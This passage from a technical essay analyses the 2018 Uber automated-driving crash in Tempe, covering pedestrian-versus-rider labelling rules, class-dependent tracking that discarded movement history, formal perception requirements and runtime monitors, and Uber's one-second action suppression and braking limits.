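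Annotators also need a way to tell pedestrians from riders in a single picture. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used test: anybody with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. A person walking beside a bicycle meets this test, but the annotator has to be able to see her feet. From the side, the bicycle's frame may hide them, and from far away she can look like somebody riding slowly. The test also labels a cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot down as a pedestrian, then as a rider when he sets off. It relies on posture, but the software that predicts people's paths needs to know how fast they are likely to move. Longer instructions can settle more of these cases, but annotators struggle to remember them all, and the guide itself becomes a source of mistakes.

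Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, treat labelling rules as explicit requirements. Each rule states what the annotator must do in which situation, why, and how somebody will check it. Their worked example, an emergency braking system for city streets, puts people pushing bicycles or scooters in the pedestrian class and people riding them in the rider class. The classes are separate because the prediction software assumes a typical speed for each, and the car needs to brake earlier for a fast scooter than for a walker.

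The example also sets targets for annotators, who must find more than 99% of road users and distinguish pedestrians from riders with a precision above 95%. If that means the precision of the pedestrian label, it counts only objects labelled as pedestrians, so annotators could label every person pushing a bicycle as a rider and still meet the target. The example sets minimum shares for wheelchair users, e-scooter users and children, but none for people pushing bicycles. Although Peng and colleagues assigned people pushing bicycles to a class, a supplier could meet these quotas with a data set that contained none of them. They have so far evaluated the method by working through this example and comparing it with a list of 18 known annotation errors, so its effect on real labels is unknown.

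### Whether labels and models follow the rules

Vats and colleagues found that Waymo's annotators often break Waymo's own labelling rules. In one example, annotators followed a rule at one moment in a scene and broke it at another. Vats and colleagues therefore did not trust the published labels as a test, and picked out by hand 101 images in which the pedestrian labels did follow the instructions.

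They used these images to test whether an AI model could apply the written rules directly. Google's Gemini 2.5 outlined pedestrians with an average overlap of about 68% with the correct outline when prompted with only the word "pedestrian", and 69% when given the full instructions. A system that used one copy of the model to mark pedestrians and another to check the result against the relevant rules reached about 81%. It still sometimes labelled cyclists as pedestrians. In one image, it correctly removed one cyclist from the pedestrian class but left another in.

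Models that learn only from labelled examples do not reliably learn the rules that the labels follow. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video models on their data, and more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one of the 243 rules. Some of these violations may be less alarming than they sound, because two of the rules require every prediction to include a road user and, except for traffic lights, a location. A model that is not confident enough to assign any label breaks both. But all six models also produced contradictions, such as labelling a traffic light red and green at once.

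Giunchiglia and colleagues could remove every rule violation by correcting the models' output afterwards. Their simplest method changes as few labels as possible, which can make the wrong correction. Suppose a model labels a person pushing a bicycle "cyclist", "push object" and "move towards", with a valid location. The rules forbid a cyclist to push an object. The right correction takes two changes, removing "cyclist" and adding "pedestrian", but deleting "push object" takes only one. The program would therefore delete the best clue that she was on foot and return a consistent description of a cyclist. In the experiments, this method lowered the models' accuracy. Methods that also took into account how reliable each label was did better, and adding the rules to the training as well raised the best model's score slightly, from 30.78 to 31.81 out of 100. Even then, the rules guarantee only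 that the labels are consistent with each other, so a person pushing a bicycle could still be labelled as a cyclist moving towards the car.

### Throwing out the doubtful examples

Where annotators disagree about an object, a developer has to decide what to do with it. Schwirten and colleagues tested the cheapest option, which is to remove it. They worked with EuroCity Persons, a collection of street images that serves as a standard benchmark for pedestrian detectors, and measured ambiguity by how annotators would answer a single question: is this a human being? The possible answers are yes, no and can't tell. In words, their formula is:

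ambiguity = 1 − (share of definite answers) × 2 × |(share of yes among the definite answers) − ½|

The result is 0 if everybody gives the same definite answer, and 1 if the definite answers split evenly or nobody can tell. The published benchmark contains only final labels, so Schwirten and colleagues used a model to estimate how a group of annotators would have answered.

They trained one detector on all the data and another without the objects that scored 0.65 or more for ambiguity. The second detector produced fewer false detections. It also did better on a combined measure of missed pedestrians and false detections, except when the test included heavily hidden people. Its recall, the share of real pedestrians it found, was slightly lower in every test, with the largest drop for people who were 40 to 80% hidden. Ambiguous objects are often partly hidden, so the filter had removed a disproportionate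 number of partly hidden objects from the training data.

The threshold is strict enough to remove a figure that most annotators think is a person. If ten annotators look at a dim figure by the road, and six say it is a person, three say it is not and one cannot tell, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 2 × (⅔ − ½), or 0.70, and the filter removes the figure. If the developer deletes the label but keeps the image, and does not mark that area to be ignored, the detector will learn to treat the figure as background.

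Reducing false detections can improve safety as well as comfort, because a more precise detector gives a developer less reason to build in a delay like Uber's one-second wait. But average performance can improve while performance on a rare case gets worse. If a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and 20 of them are pushing bicycles, a detector that misses all 20 loses only 0.2 percentage points of recall. Instead of this kind of pruning, Salay and Czarnecki ask for extra examples wherever the risk is greatest.

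The experiment did not test the bicycle case. A clearly visible person pushing a bicycle is obviously human, so she would get a low ambiguity score and stay in the data. But if the same filter were applied to the question "pedestrian or rider?", it would remove many of the examples that a requirement about people pushing bicycles depends on, because annotators disagree about how to label people with bicycles. If the developer cleaned the test set in the same way, the loss might not show up in the test results. Schwirten and colleagues found that removing ambiguous objects from the test data improved every score for both detectors, although the detectors had not changed.

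They do recommend that, before pruning, developers check whether any type of object is over-represented above the threshold. If the pruned set is no longer representative, developers should collect or generate more examples. The advice is sensible, but it works only for types of object that somebody thinks to check.

### Looking for rare cases in existing data

Recordings may already contain the missing examples, if developers can find them. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models can search for such examples. It combines 423,798 images from 11 driving data sets, including EuroCity Persons. Annotators checked every image for 90 rare classes of object and scene, and the work took eight months. Each of the 30 rarest classes appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images set aside for training and validation.

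The models then had to rank the images by how well they matched a description or a few sample pictures. The measure was mean average precision, which reaches 100% only if a search puts every relevant image ahead of every irrelevant one. The best model without special training scored 14.27%. Small objects were much harder to find. BLIP2, one of the models tested, scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third, which suggests that distant pedestrians would also be hard to find. The models also confused related things. A search for medical staff returned medical vehicles, and a search for cows returned road signs with cows on them. A search for people pushing bicycles might similarly return riders and parked bicycles.

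The 90 classes include people with sticks or crutches, wheelchairs, pushchairs, shopping carts, bicycle trailers, and bicycles on the back or roof of a vehicle. There is no class for a person pushing a bicycle. The images do contain such people, and Schwirten and colleagues use one example from EuroCity Persons to illustrate the foot-on-the-ground test. The class may be missing because people pushing bicycles are too common in European cities to count as rare. The labels do not record how many there are, so a developer who wanted to know would have to use a text search or go through the images again by hand.

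## Losing an object's movement history when its label changes

A car can measure where an object is going without identifying it. As a person walks across a road, the lidar returns from her body shift sideways from one scan to the next, however the software classifies her. Uber's ADS had lidar positions for Herzberg from 5.2 seconds before the impact, but each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

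### How software turns positions into movement

To measure movement, software has to work out which detection in the new scan is the same object as which detection in the last one. Engineers call this tracking. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, describe a common method based on the Kalman filter, a procedure for combining a prediction with an imprecise measurement. For each object, the tracker stores a position, size, heading and velocity, and an estimate of how uncertain these are. It then repeats four steps with every scan:

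1. It predicts where each object should be now: predicted position = last position + velocity × time since the last scan.
2. It pairs the new detections with the predicted positions, choosing the pairs whose outlines match best overall.
3. It corrects each estimate: new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position). K lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the prediction is less certain than the measurement. The tracker corrects the velocity in a similar way, so an object that keeps turning up to the right of its predicted position acquires a rightward velocity.
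4. It starts a new track for any sufficiently confident detection that it could not pair, and deletes a track after several scans without a match.

Path prediction extends the result a few seconds into the future. Uber's ADS did this using the object's past positions and its goal.

Software has to track an object for a while before it can estimate the object's velocity accurately. Suppose a lidar scans ten times a second and measures a person's position with a typical error of 10 cm. Two consecutive positions then give her velocity with a typical error of √2 × 0.1 m ÷ 0.1 s, or 1.4 metres per second. That is an ordinary walking speed, so the software can't distinguish walking from standing still. With two positions a second apart, the error falls to 0.14 metres per second, which is small enough to distinguish them.

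### Six metres of walking

A pedestrian walking at a steady 1.4 metres per second, slightly slower than Herzberg probably did, would cover 1.4 × 4.4 = 6.2 metres between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds before the impact. That is about one and a half times the width of a traffic lane on North Mill Avenue. Comparing her first and last positions would show that she was crossing, but a predictor that discards her earlier positions whenever her label changes never makes that comparison. If the label changes every 0.2 seconds, the predictor never has more than 28 cm of movement to work with. If it also assumes that an object without a history is stationary, it may treat her as stationary after every change, although she has moved 28 cm since the previous one.

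Lost history explains part of the crash timeline. After the class changes at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds, and after each of several changes between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, the ADS had no movement history for Herzberg and predicted that she would stay where she was. But its predictions were also wrong during two longer stretches when her class did not change. She was "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds, and the ADS treated every such object as stationary. She was a "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk 1.5 metres sideways, yet the ADS kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. Keeping her history would therefore not have been enough if the ADS had continued to give it so little weight. The NTSB notes that path prediction relied on many factors beyond those in its timeline, so nobody outside Uber can tell exactly how the ADS weighed an object's past movement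 against its assumed goal.

When the lidar first detected Herzberg, the ADS also treated her unknown speed as zero. A Kalman filter may start a track at zero velocity too, but it can record that this figure is very uncertain, so that the planner allows for movement in any direction. This helps only if the stated uncertainty is realistic. Osterburg and colleagues warn that underestimating it may lead to unsafe behaviour, and found standard trackers of this type severely overconfident on nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

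The unstated requirement is that the system should keep an object's movement history when the object's label changes. A driver who takes a dark shape for a bin bag, and then realises it is a dog, still remembers that it was moving towards the road, and nobody would think of telling her to remember it.

The NTSB explains why Uber introduced action suppression, but not why the system discarded an object's movement history when its label changed. The design could be defensible, because a sudden change of label may mean that the tracker has mistakenly jumped to another nearby object, in which case the old positions belong to something else. The loss of history may also have been an unintended side effect of how the software was organised.

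### Trackers that depend on the class

Published trackers have failed in much the same way as the one at Tempe. *QDTrack* (2022), which describes a way of following objects in video by their appearance, includes a case where a rider's bicycle is hidden and the detector changes the class from "rider" to "pedestrian". The tracker then loses the person because it matches objects only within the same category. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) notes that a misjudged class can easily interrupt any tracker with this restriction. Its own tracker matches detections regardless of class, then gives each track the class that appears most often in it.

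The usual way of scoring trackers may have hidden the problem. *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (2022) compares two trackers. The first follows an object perfectly but gets its class slightly wrong, while the second gets the class right but does not follow the object at all. One established measure scores the first 0 and the second 33. A team that relied on this measure would have little reason to make tracking work when the class is wrong.

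The idea of separating an object's movement from its class was in print before the crash. In December 2017, *Track, then Decide* (Ošep, Mehner and colleagues, 2017) presented a tracker that follows image regions without needing to know what they are. It classifies the whole track when it has enough information, and can keep following an object that it cannot identify. It performed about as well as leading methods on cars and pedestrians. Uber could not simply have copied it, because it worked from camera images and Uber's system relied mainly on lidar to classify Herzberg.

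### A requirement that a computer can check

In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) use the Tempe crash to argue that developers should state what they expect of perception software in a formal language. They blame the failed path prediction on the lack of a consistent class. Their Requirement 1 is that the system must give every new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears.

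Ordinary tests of image classifiers score each frame separately, so they cannot express this requirement. A tester has to be able to pick out an object in one frame, remember it, and look at the same object later. The logic that Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, allows this. In it, Requirement 1 becomes:

□ ∀Id₁@x. [ (C(Id₁) = 0 ⇒ A) ∧ (C(Id₁) > 0 ⇒ B) ]

A = ◇ [ τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≥ 1 ∧ □ ∃Id₂. (Id₁ = Id₂ ∧ C(Id₂) > 0) ]

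B = □ ∀Id₃. [ (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₃ = Id₁) ⇒ C(Id₁) = C(Id₃) ]

The square means "in this and every later frame", and the diamond means "in this or some later frame". ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if … then". C(Id) is the object's class, or 0 if it has none. @x stores the moment when the checker picked out the object, so τ − x is the number of seconds since then and F − x is the number of frames. In words, if an object has no class, it must get one within a second and have one from then on (A). If it already has a class, it must keep that class in every later frame (B).

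The formula does not quite match the English sentence. Read literally, the "there is" in A requires an object that starts without a class to appear in every later frame of the recording. A pedestrian who gets a class in time and then walks out of view would violate the formula. Replacing "there is" with a condition on any later appearance of the object would fix this, but somebody has to check the formal version too to catch such errors.

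Hekmatnejad and colleagues test the formula on six frames, covering a fifth of a second, from the KITTI collection of driving recordings. The object detector SqueezeDet labelled the images, and the researchers numbered the objects by hand. Object 2 is labelled cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian and cyclist in successive frames, which violates Requirement 1. The researchers also suggest a looser version, in which the class only has to be right in four frames out of five. If "cyclist" is right, object 2 fails this version too, because its class is right in only three frames out of five.

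One of those changes may be a numbering mistake. In some frames, the detector draws a wide box labelled "cyclist" and a narrower one labelled "pedestrian" inside it, presumably around the same person. In the fifth frame, the wide box is missing and the number 2 is on a box that closely matches the narrow one from the frame before. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that some objects in this data are not tracked correctly. The earlier change, in the third frame, looks genuine because the box is about as wide as before. Even in six frames, the result depends partly on how detections are matched to objects.

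### Applying the requirement to the crash

Uber's ADS violated Requirement 1, but when it did so depends on details that the English sentence doesn't specify. The table applies if the checker knows that all the detections were of one person.

| Clock starts at | Changes of class in the first second | Status of "other" | First violation before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detection, 5.6 s | Not allowed | Either | 5.2 s |
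| Radar detection, 5.6 s | Allowed | No class | 4.6 s |
| Radar detection, 5.6 s | Allowed | A class | 4.2 s |
| Lidar detection, 5.2 s | Allowed | Either | About 3.8 s |

Even on the most lenient reading, a checker could have reported the problem almost two seconds before the last moment when ordinary braking would have stopped the car short of Herzberg. But it would have reported only that the label was unstable, not where she was going.

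A stable label can also be wrong. If the ADS had classified Herzberg as a vehicle throughout, it would have satisfied Requirement 1 while predicting that she would drive along the next lane. Giving each track its most frequent class would not have solved this. Measured by total duration, the most frequent class at 1.5 seconds before impact was either "other" or "vehicle", depending on how long each lasted during the second when the label alternated between them. It could not have been "pedestrian", because the ADS never assigned that class.

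The requirement could also penalise correct behaviour. One second after the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still nearly 300 feet away. Sensors usually get more detail as a car approaches, so a good classifier should sometimes revise its classification. Suppose the ADS had switched from "vehicle" to "pedestrian" at 2.6 seconds and stayed there. That correction would have been useful, but it would have violated Requirement 1. A developer under pressure to pass the test could lock in whatever class the software chose first.

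Requirement 1 compares the classes of detections that share an identification number, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a separate tracker assigns those numbers correctly. The NTSB writes that Uber's ADS perceived Herzberg as a new object after each change of class. The record does not show whether the software also gave her a new number each time. If it did, a checker using those numbers would have found a series of short-lived objects, each with one unchanging class, and no violation of the rule against changing class.

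Where reliable ID numbers aren't available, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest treating detections as the same object if their outlines overlap. Their example also requires the two detections to have the same class. A checker meant to detect class changes must drop that condition, since it would exclude those changes.

### Making movement independent of the label

A different requirement would deal with the lost history directly:

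> A change in an object's class must not erase its past positions or reset its estimated velocity.

This requirement lets the software reclassify an object whenever the evidence changes. It is also easy to test. An engineer can take a recording, keep the positions fixed, change the labels at random, and compare the velocity estimates before and after, all without knowing the true class of any object. The requirement is an invariant of the kind Salay and Czarnecki recommend for things that nobody can fully define. Uber's software would presumably have failed this test at the first changed label.

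The requirement should allow the software some use of the class. Osterburg and colleagues point out that pedestrians may change direction abruptly, while a car's steering limits how it can move sideways. They compared trackers whose uncertainty settings varied by class with one that used the same settings for everything. Tuning the settings for each class raised the overall tracking score from 73.3 to 73.8 out of 100 and reduced the number of times the tracker confused one object with another from 226 to 208. The gain is small and may be overstated, because they tuned and scored the trackers on the same recordings, but it is a reason to let the class influence how much weight the tracker gives a new measurement. The velocity estimate will then shift slightly when the class changes, so somebody has to choose a tolerance for the test.

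Keeping the history also carries a risk. If the tracker has jumped from a parked car to a person standing beside it, the combined history will show an object that suddenly moved several feet. The sensible safeguard is to check whether the jump is physically plausible. A change of class is a poor substitute for that check, because the class can change when the object has hardly moved, as Herzberg's did.

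Even a good velocity estimate helps only if the predictor uses it. For about a second, the ADS kept the label "bicycle" and had a movement history, but it still predicted the wrong path. A fuller requirement would also make the predicted path start in the direction the object is moving, unless there is evidence that the object is about to turn or stop. This would also cover objects classified as "other".

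### Checking afterwards and checking on the road

Hekmatnejad and colleagues designed their checker to run offline, on a finished recording. That suits Requirement 1, because a checker can confirm that an object's class stayed the same "until it disappears" only after the object has gone. Offline checking can find faults across thousands of hours of test driving, and engineers can repeat it whenever they change the software, but it cannot prevent a collision during the recorded drive.

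Online monitoring checks the output while the car is driving. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that does this for a closely related logic. The tool receives one frame at a time and stores only as many as the rule needs. If a rule refers to future frames, the monitor has to wait for them before it can give a result. At ten frames a second, a rule that depends on the next five frames delays the result by half a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels 33 feet. To avoid this delay, Requirement 1 would need rewriting as a rule about past frames, for instance that an object present in the previous frame must have the same class now.

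Balakrishnan and colleagues tried two rules, neither of which mentions the class:

- If the detector is more than 80% confident of an object well inside the image, the object must also have been there in the previous frame, with a confidence above 70%.
- An object's outline must overlap its outline in the previous frame by at least 30%.

The rule about confidence could catch the case that Requirement 1 misses. If a tracker gives a person a new number when her classification changes, a "new" object suddenly appears in the middle of the road. Whether this would have raised an alarm at Tempe depends on the ADS's confidence in its detections, which the NTSB's timeline does not include.

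The printed formula for the overlap rule is much weaker than the rule's English sentence. It requires only that the previous frame contain some object for which "if it has the same number, the outlines overlap" is true. Any object with a different number makes that statement true, so a parked car elsewhere in the image is enough to satisfy it. The formula for Requirement 1 also differs from its English sentence, but it is stricter in one respect.

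Balakrishnan and colleagues ran PerceMon in a driving simulator, in scenes that included a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset. Checking the confidence rule took about 14 millionths of a second per frame with five objects and 540 millionths with ten. Both times are negligible for a car that processes ten frames a second, but doubling the number of objects increased the time almost fortyfold, and a busy street can contain far more than ten. The published results cover only computing time, not how many errors the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised. Designers would need both figures for a car that braked for every unstable label.

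More recent work tries to make monitors less dependent on labels. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that converting sensor data into discrete statements, such as "this is a pedestrian", is often brittle. Their monitor uses a learned model's internal numerical representations, but they tested it on object-handling tasks for a robot, not on driving. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, estimate safety-related quantities from images and attach a statistical guarantee to the result. The guarantee held on real driving data from Waymo. Such guarantees generally assume that new scenes resemble those used to calibrate the monitor, so they provide less assurance in situations that rarely appear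 in the recordings.

### Uber's correction and the replay

After the crash, Uber corrected its system to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, which meets the requirement that reclassifying an object not erase its movement history. The NTSB does not specify whether Uber also stopped treating objects of class "other" as stationary.

Uber reported to the NTSB that its September 2018 software, when run on the crash data, would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The car was then about 250 feet from the point of impact and needed roughly 140 feet to stop without emergency braking, so if the report is accurate, it would have stopped well short of that point.

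Until the software in a replay first acts differently from the real car, the recorded data are exactly what the sensors would have picked up, so the replay is good evidence of what the software would have detected and predicted. Once the simulated car brakes, it is no longer where the real car was, and the recording shows the road from the wrong place. A simulator must calculate what the sensors would have measured. This matters little here, because the important decisions all came before the braking, and the stopping distance can be found with simple arithmetic.

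However, the replay provides little evidence about whether keeping the track history helped. The new software reportedly classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, 0.7 seconds after the lidar first detected her. If it then kept that label, the new tracking method had no later label changes to handle, and a better classifier could have produced the whole improvement.

Uber could have separated the effects of the two changes by running the March software with only the track history restored, then with only the new crossing goal, and then with both. The first run would have been the most informative, because the old classifier would still have kept changing the object's label.

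One successful replay of the crash also does not show how the software would perform on other roads. Uber's engineers knew which case the software had to handle, and it is not clear from the public account whether they used the crash recording to train or adjust it. If they did, the replay partly tested the software on a case it had already been fitted to. The replay also does not measure how often the same version braked unnecessarily, and a system that stopped for every unidentified object would have passed this test even though it would be useless in traffic.

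An outside investigator could address most of these doubts by running the old and new versions of the software on recordings the developer had not seen, including many with nobody in the road. Testing small variations on the crash would also help. When Volvo simulated how its own factory braking system would have responded, it varied the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle to produce 20 versions of her movement, although it assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber's replay used real sensor data, but the NTSB reports its result only for the crash as it happened.

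## Delayed and limited emergency braking

The ADS did not predict that the car would hit Herzberg until 1.2 seconds before impact, and its design then kept it from braking for one second. Volvo's factory emergency braking, which might have acted slightly earlier, was off. Uber's decisions about emergencies led to the one-second delay, the shutoff of Volvo's system, and the limits on how hard and how suddenly the ADS could brake.

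### The rules for an emergency

The ADS limited jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) to 5 metres per second cubed, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Tempe police calculated from the car's capabilities and the road's friction that the car itself could brake harder there, at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared.

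If braking within these limits would not prevent a collision, the ADS began its one-second action suppression. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It then recalculated and braked if the permitted braking would now prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the severity of a crash.

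The second calculation would rarely give a better result than the first. An emergency was by definition something the ADS could not avoid within its limits, and at 44 mph a one-second wait brought the car 20 metres closer. The ADS could brake hard only if the hazard had eased during that second, for instance because a pedestrian had walked on or the software had revised its prediction. It would never brake hard for a real hazard that stayed in the way. The preliminary and final accounts of whether the ADS could brake in an emergency therefore differ less than they seem to.

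The rules also meant that the car would brake much less if it recognised an obstacle slightly too late. If the car is travelling at 44 mph towards an obstacle it cannot steer around, it needs about 41 metres to stop within both limits. If the ADS recognises the obstacle at 40 metres, the same braking would reduce the impact speed to about 8 mph. But because this would not prevent the collision, the ADS would instead wait for a second and then slow gradually over the last 20 metres. The NTSB does not report how gradual this slowdown was, but even at 3 metres per second squared, the car would hit the obstacle at about 36 mph.

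### Why Uber made the ADS wait

Uber told investigators only after the crash that it used action suppression because it was worried about false alarms. In November 2018, however, Business Insider reported on internal emails written before the crash.

In a November 2017 email, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They wrote that emergency actions carried a risk if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not attentive, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". A few weeks later they restored some of its ability to swerve, but not to brake hard. It is unclear whether the one-second rule began with this email or was a later refinement.

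The email supports what Uber later told investigators, and it also shows a flaw in the engineers' reasoning. They counted an operator's failure to take over as a reason against hard braking, because nobody would then correct a needless stop. But if the operator fails to take over when the hazard is real, nobody brakes for it.

The engineers may also have wanted a smoother ride. Two days before their email, a member of the product team had sent out a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration planned for the end of the year. According to leaked figures reported by MyJoyOnline, Uber's cars had at one stage averaged only two miles between bad experiences such as hard stops, which would mean five or six on a ride as long as the Tempe loop. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. *Uber's quest for a "smoother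 ride" brought them down* attributes the mistake to pressure from an important demonstration for Uber's new chief executive. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, and the engineers gave only safety as their reason.

On either account, the delay was a choice. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls it "a feature, not a bug".

The NTSB gives no separate reason for Uber's decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, beyond describing the operator as the main safeguard in emergencies. Concern about false alarms explains this decision less well than it explains the one-second delay, because the decision applied only after the ADS had spent that second checking whether the hazard was real.

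The ADS did not alert the operator when action suppression began, although she was supposed to take over during that second. Concern about false alarms is also a poor reason to omit this alert. Needless alerts can annoy an operator, and too many may teach her to ignore them, but unlike needless braking, they do not cause rear-end collisions.

### What the second cost

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of what was at stake. These figures are an illustration and not a finding of the investigation. They assume that the car was travelling at a steady 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, when it began to brake. If it slows at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d*, its speed on impact is:

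v = √(v₀² − 2ad)

Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 28 metres to stop. It was about 24 metres from Herzberg when action suppression began, 1.2 seconds before impact, and about 4 metres away when suppression ended. The table shows the speed at which the car would have hit somebody at that distance.

| Assumed braking | Starts at 1.2 s (24 m away) | Starts at 0.2 s (4 m away) |
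|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph | 41 mph |
| 7 m/s² after a 0.3 s brake delay | 26 mph | 44 mph |
| Builds up within Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | 44 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (the car's estimated capability) | Stops 2 m short | 40 mph |
| 9 m/s² after a 0.3 s brake delay | 18 mph | 44 mph |

In this illustration, braking after one second instead of immediately raises the impact speed from 17 to 41 mph, so the car hits with about six times as much energy. The recorded impact speed was slightly lower, at 39 mph, because the car was already slowing for its right turn.

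If Uber had removed the one-second pause but kept the jerk limit, braking would have built up so slowly that the car would still have been doing about 35 mph when it reached Herzberg. The jerk limit has had far less attention than the pause, but in this example it takes away most of the benefit of braking earlier. Even with both removed, the ADS would not have braked hard 1.2 seconds before impact unless Uber had also allowed it to brake for a crash it could not prevent.

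The fourth row suggests that the collision was either barely unavoidable or still avoidable when the ADS recognised it. But real brakes take time to build up force, so the last row is closer to what a car could do.

Braking would also have given Herzberg more time. In the 17 mph case, the car would have reached her path about half a second later than it did, and she would probably have walked nearly three feet further by then. The damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, the side she was walking towards, so those three feet might have turned the collision into a glancing blow or a miss. The car might also still have hit the back of the bicycle.

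### The danger of braking for nothing

Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms. An operator told Business Insider that one software release made the car brake hard for anyone walking on a sidewalk in a busy part of Pittsburgh. He compared his shift to "a series of low-end collisions for three hours".

Other drivers can run into a car that stops without warning. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents on Uber's list, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB's summary does not give the number that followed hard braking, and drivers run into the back of ordinary cars too. Still, anyone at Uber who checked the list would have seen that rear-end collisions were the most common kind of crash and that there were no collisions with pedestrians.

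Later experience with driverless taxis confirms that unexpected hard braking is dangerous. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, investigated hard braking by cars from the robotaxi company Cruise. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case, counted 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Cruise recalled its software, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) identifies the danger as a rear-end collision with somebody following closely. Cruise (2024) did not accept the regulator's conclusion, citing comparisons with data on human drivers and evidence that software updates had already made unexpected braking much rarer.

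NHTSA also found that hard braking by Zoox, another robotaxi company, contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injury. In an incident described by Zoox (2025), a road user came up quickly behind one of its cars and moved across the lane from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard, which is dangerous when someone is close behind.

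Uber could not have known these figures in 2017, but they show that its engineers were weighing one risk of injury against another, not just safety against comfort. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining that pause with withholding emergency braking when a crash could not be avoided, which left the car with fewer safeguards.

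### What evidence would have justified one second

A wait is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. Over the same number of miles, that means:

F × h > M × e

F is the number of false emergencies that disappear during the wait, and h is the average harm from one needless hard stop. M is the number of real emergencies in which the operator does not act in time, and e is the average extra harm the wait causes in each.

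Cruise's figures show four injury crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events, or roughly one in 1,900. If each missed emergency led to one extra injury of similar severity, a one-second wait would have to prevent roughly 1,900 needless stops for every missed emergency to break even. The break-even number rises if we account for severity, since a pedestrian hit at 41 mph is likely to be hurt much worse than people were in most of those crashes. It falls if needless stops are riskier than the average hard stop, which is possible because NHTSA counted every hard stop above certain thresholds, whether or not it was appropriate. A developer would need data from its own cars and roads.

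Recordings from test drives could have supplied much of the evidence needed to set the length of the delay. Engineers could have listed every emergency the ADS flagged, checked which were real, and measured how long the false ones lasted. Uber's one-second delay would have been longer than necessary if nearly all the false alarms cleared within 0.2 seconds, and would have done little good if most lasted for two seconds.

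They could then have worked out how much each part of the delay raised the impact speed. In the example with immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking 1.2 seconds before impact hits at 17 mph. After a half-second delay it hits at 31 mph, and after a full second at 41 mph. The first half-second adds 14 mph and the second adds 10, so even a short delay needs a good reason when the software has recognised the danger so late.

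There is also no obvious reason for the wait to be the same in every situation, yet the rule as the NTSB describes it does not vary with speed or with the traffic behind. At 25 mph, a car covers about 11 metres in one second but needs only about 9 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, so it travels farther during the wait than it needs to stop. The car's sensors covered the road behind it, so the ADS could have braked more readily when nobody was following closely.

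It also did not account for how long the sensors had been detecting an object. By the time the ADS declared an emergency, lidar had been detecting Herzberg for four seconds. Uncertainty about how to classify her was reasonable, but a false detection that lasts four seconds and keeps getting closer to the car's path is unusual. Since the ADS treated her as a new object each time her class changed, it may have been unable to use this evidence.

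The operator's response is the hardest part of the calculation. M is small only if operators reliably notice real emergencies and respond in time, and Uber would also have had to measure how reliably they do so.

None of these figures is in the public record. Uber may have had some of them, but the engineers' email, as quoted, describes a risk without putting a number on it. In terms of how requirements go unstated, this looks like an aim without a limit. Uber wanted to prevent needless hard braking, but there is no sign that anybody had decided how much delay in real emergencies was too high a price. A usable requirement might have been:

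> A check for false alarms may delay emergency braking only for the shortest time that test data justify, given the car's speed and the traffic behind it.

Reducing the harm from an unavoidable crash was a different kind of gap, because Uber appears to have assumed that the operator would take care of it. The ADS needed a requirement of its own:

> If the ADS cannot prevent a collision, it must reduce the speed of the impact as far as it can without creating a greater danger to others.

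A human driver who sees that she is going to hit somebody keeps her foot on the brake, and she would probably not think that anyone needed to specify this. Engineers could test for the same behavior in simulation by comparing the car's impact speed with the lowest impact speed its brakes could achieve.

### Switching off Volvo's braking system

The XC90 came with a Volvo system called City Safety, which could warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety switched off whenever the experimental ADS was on.

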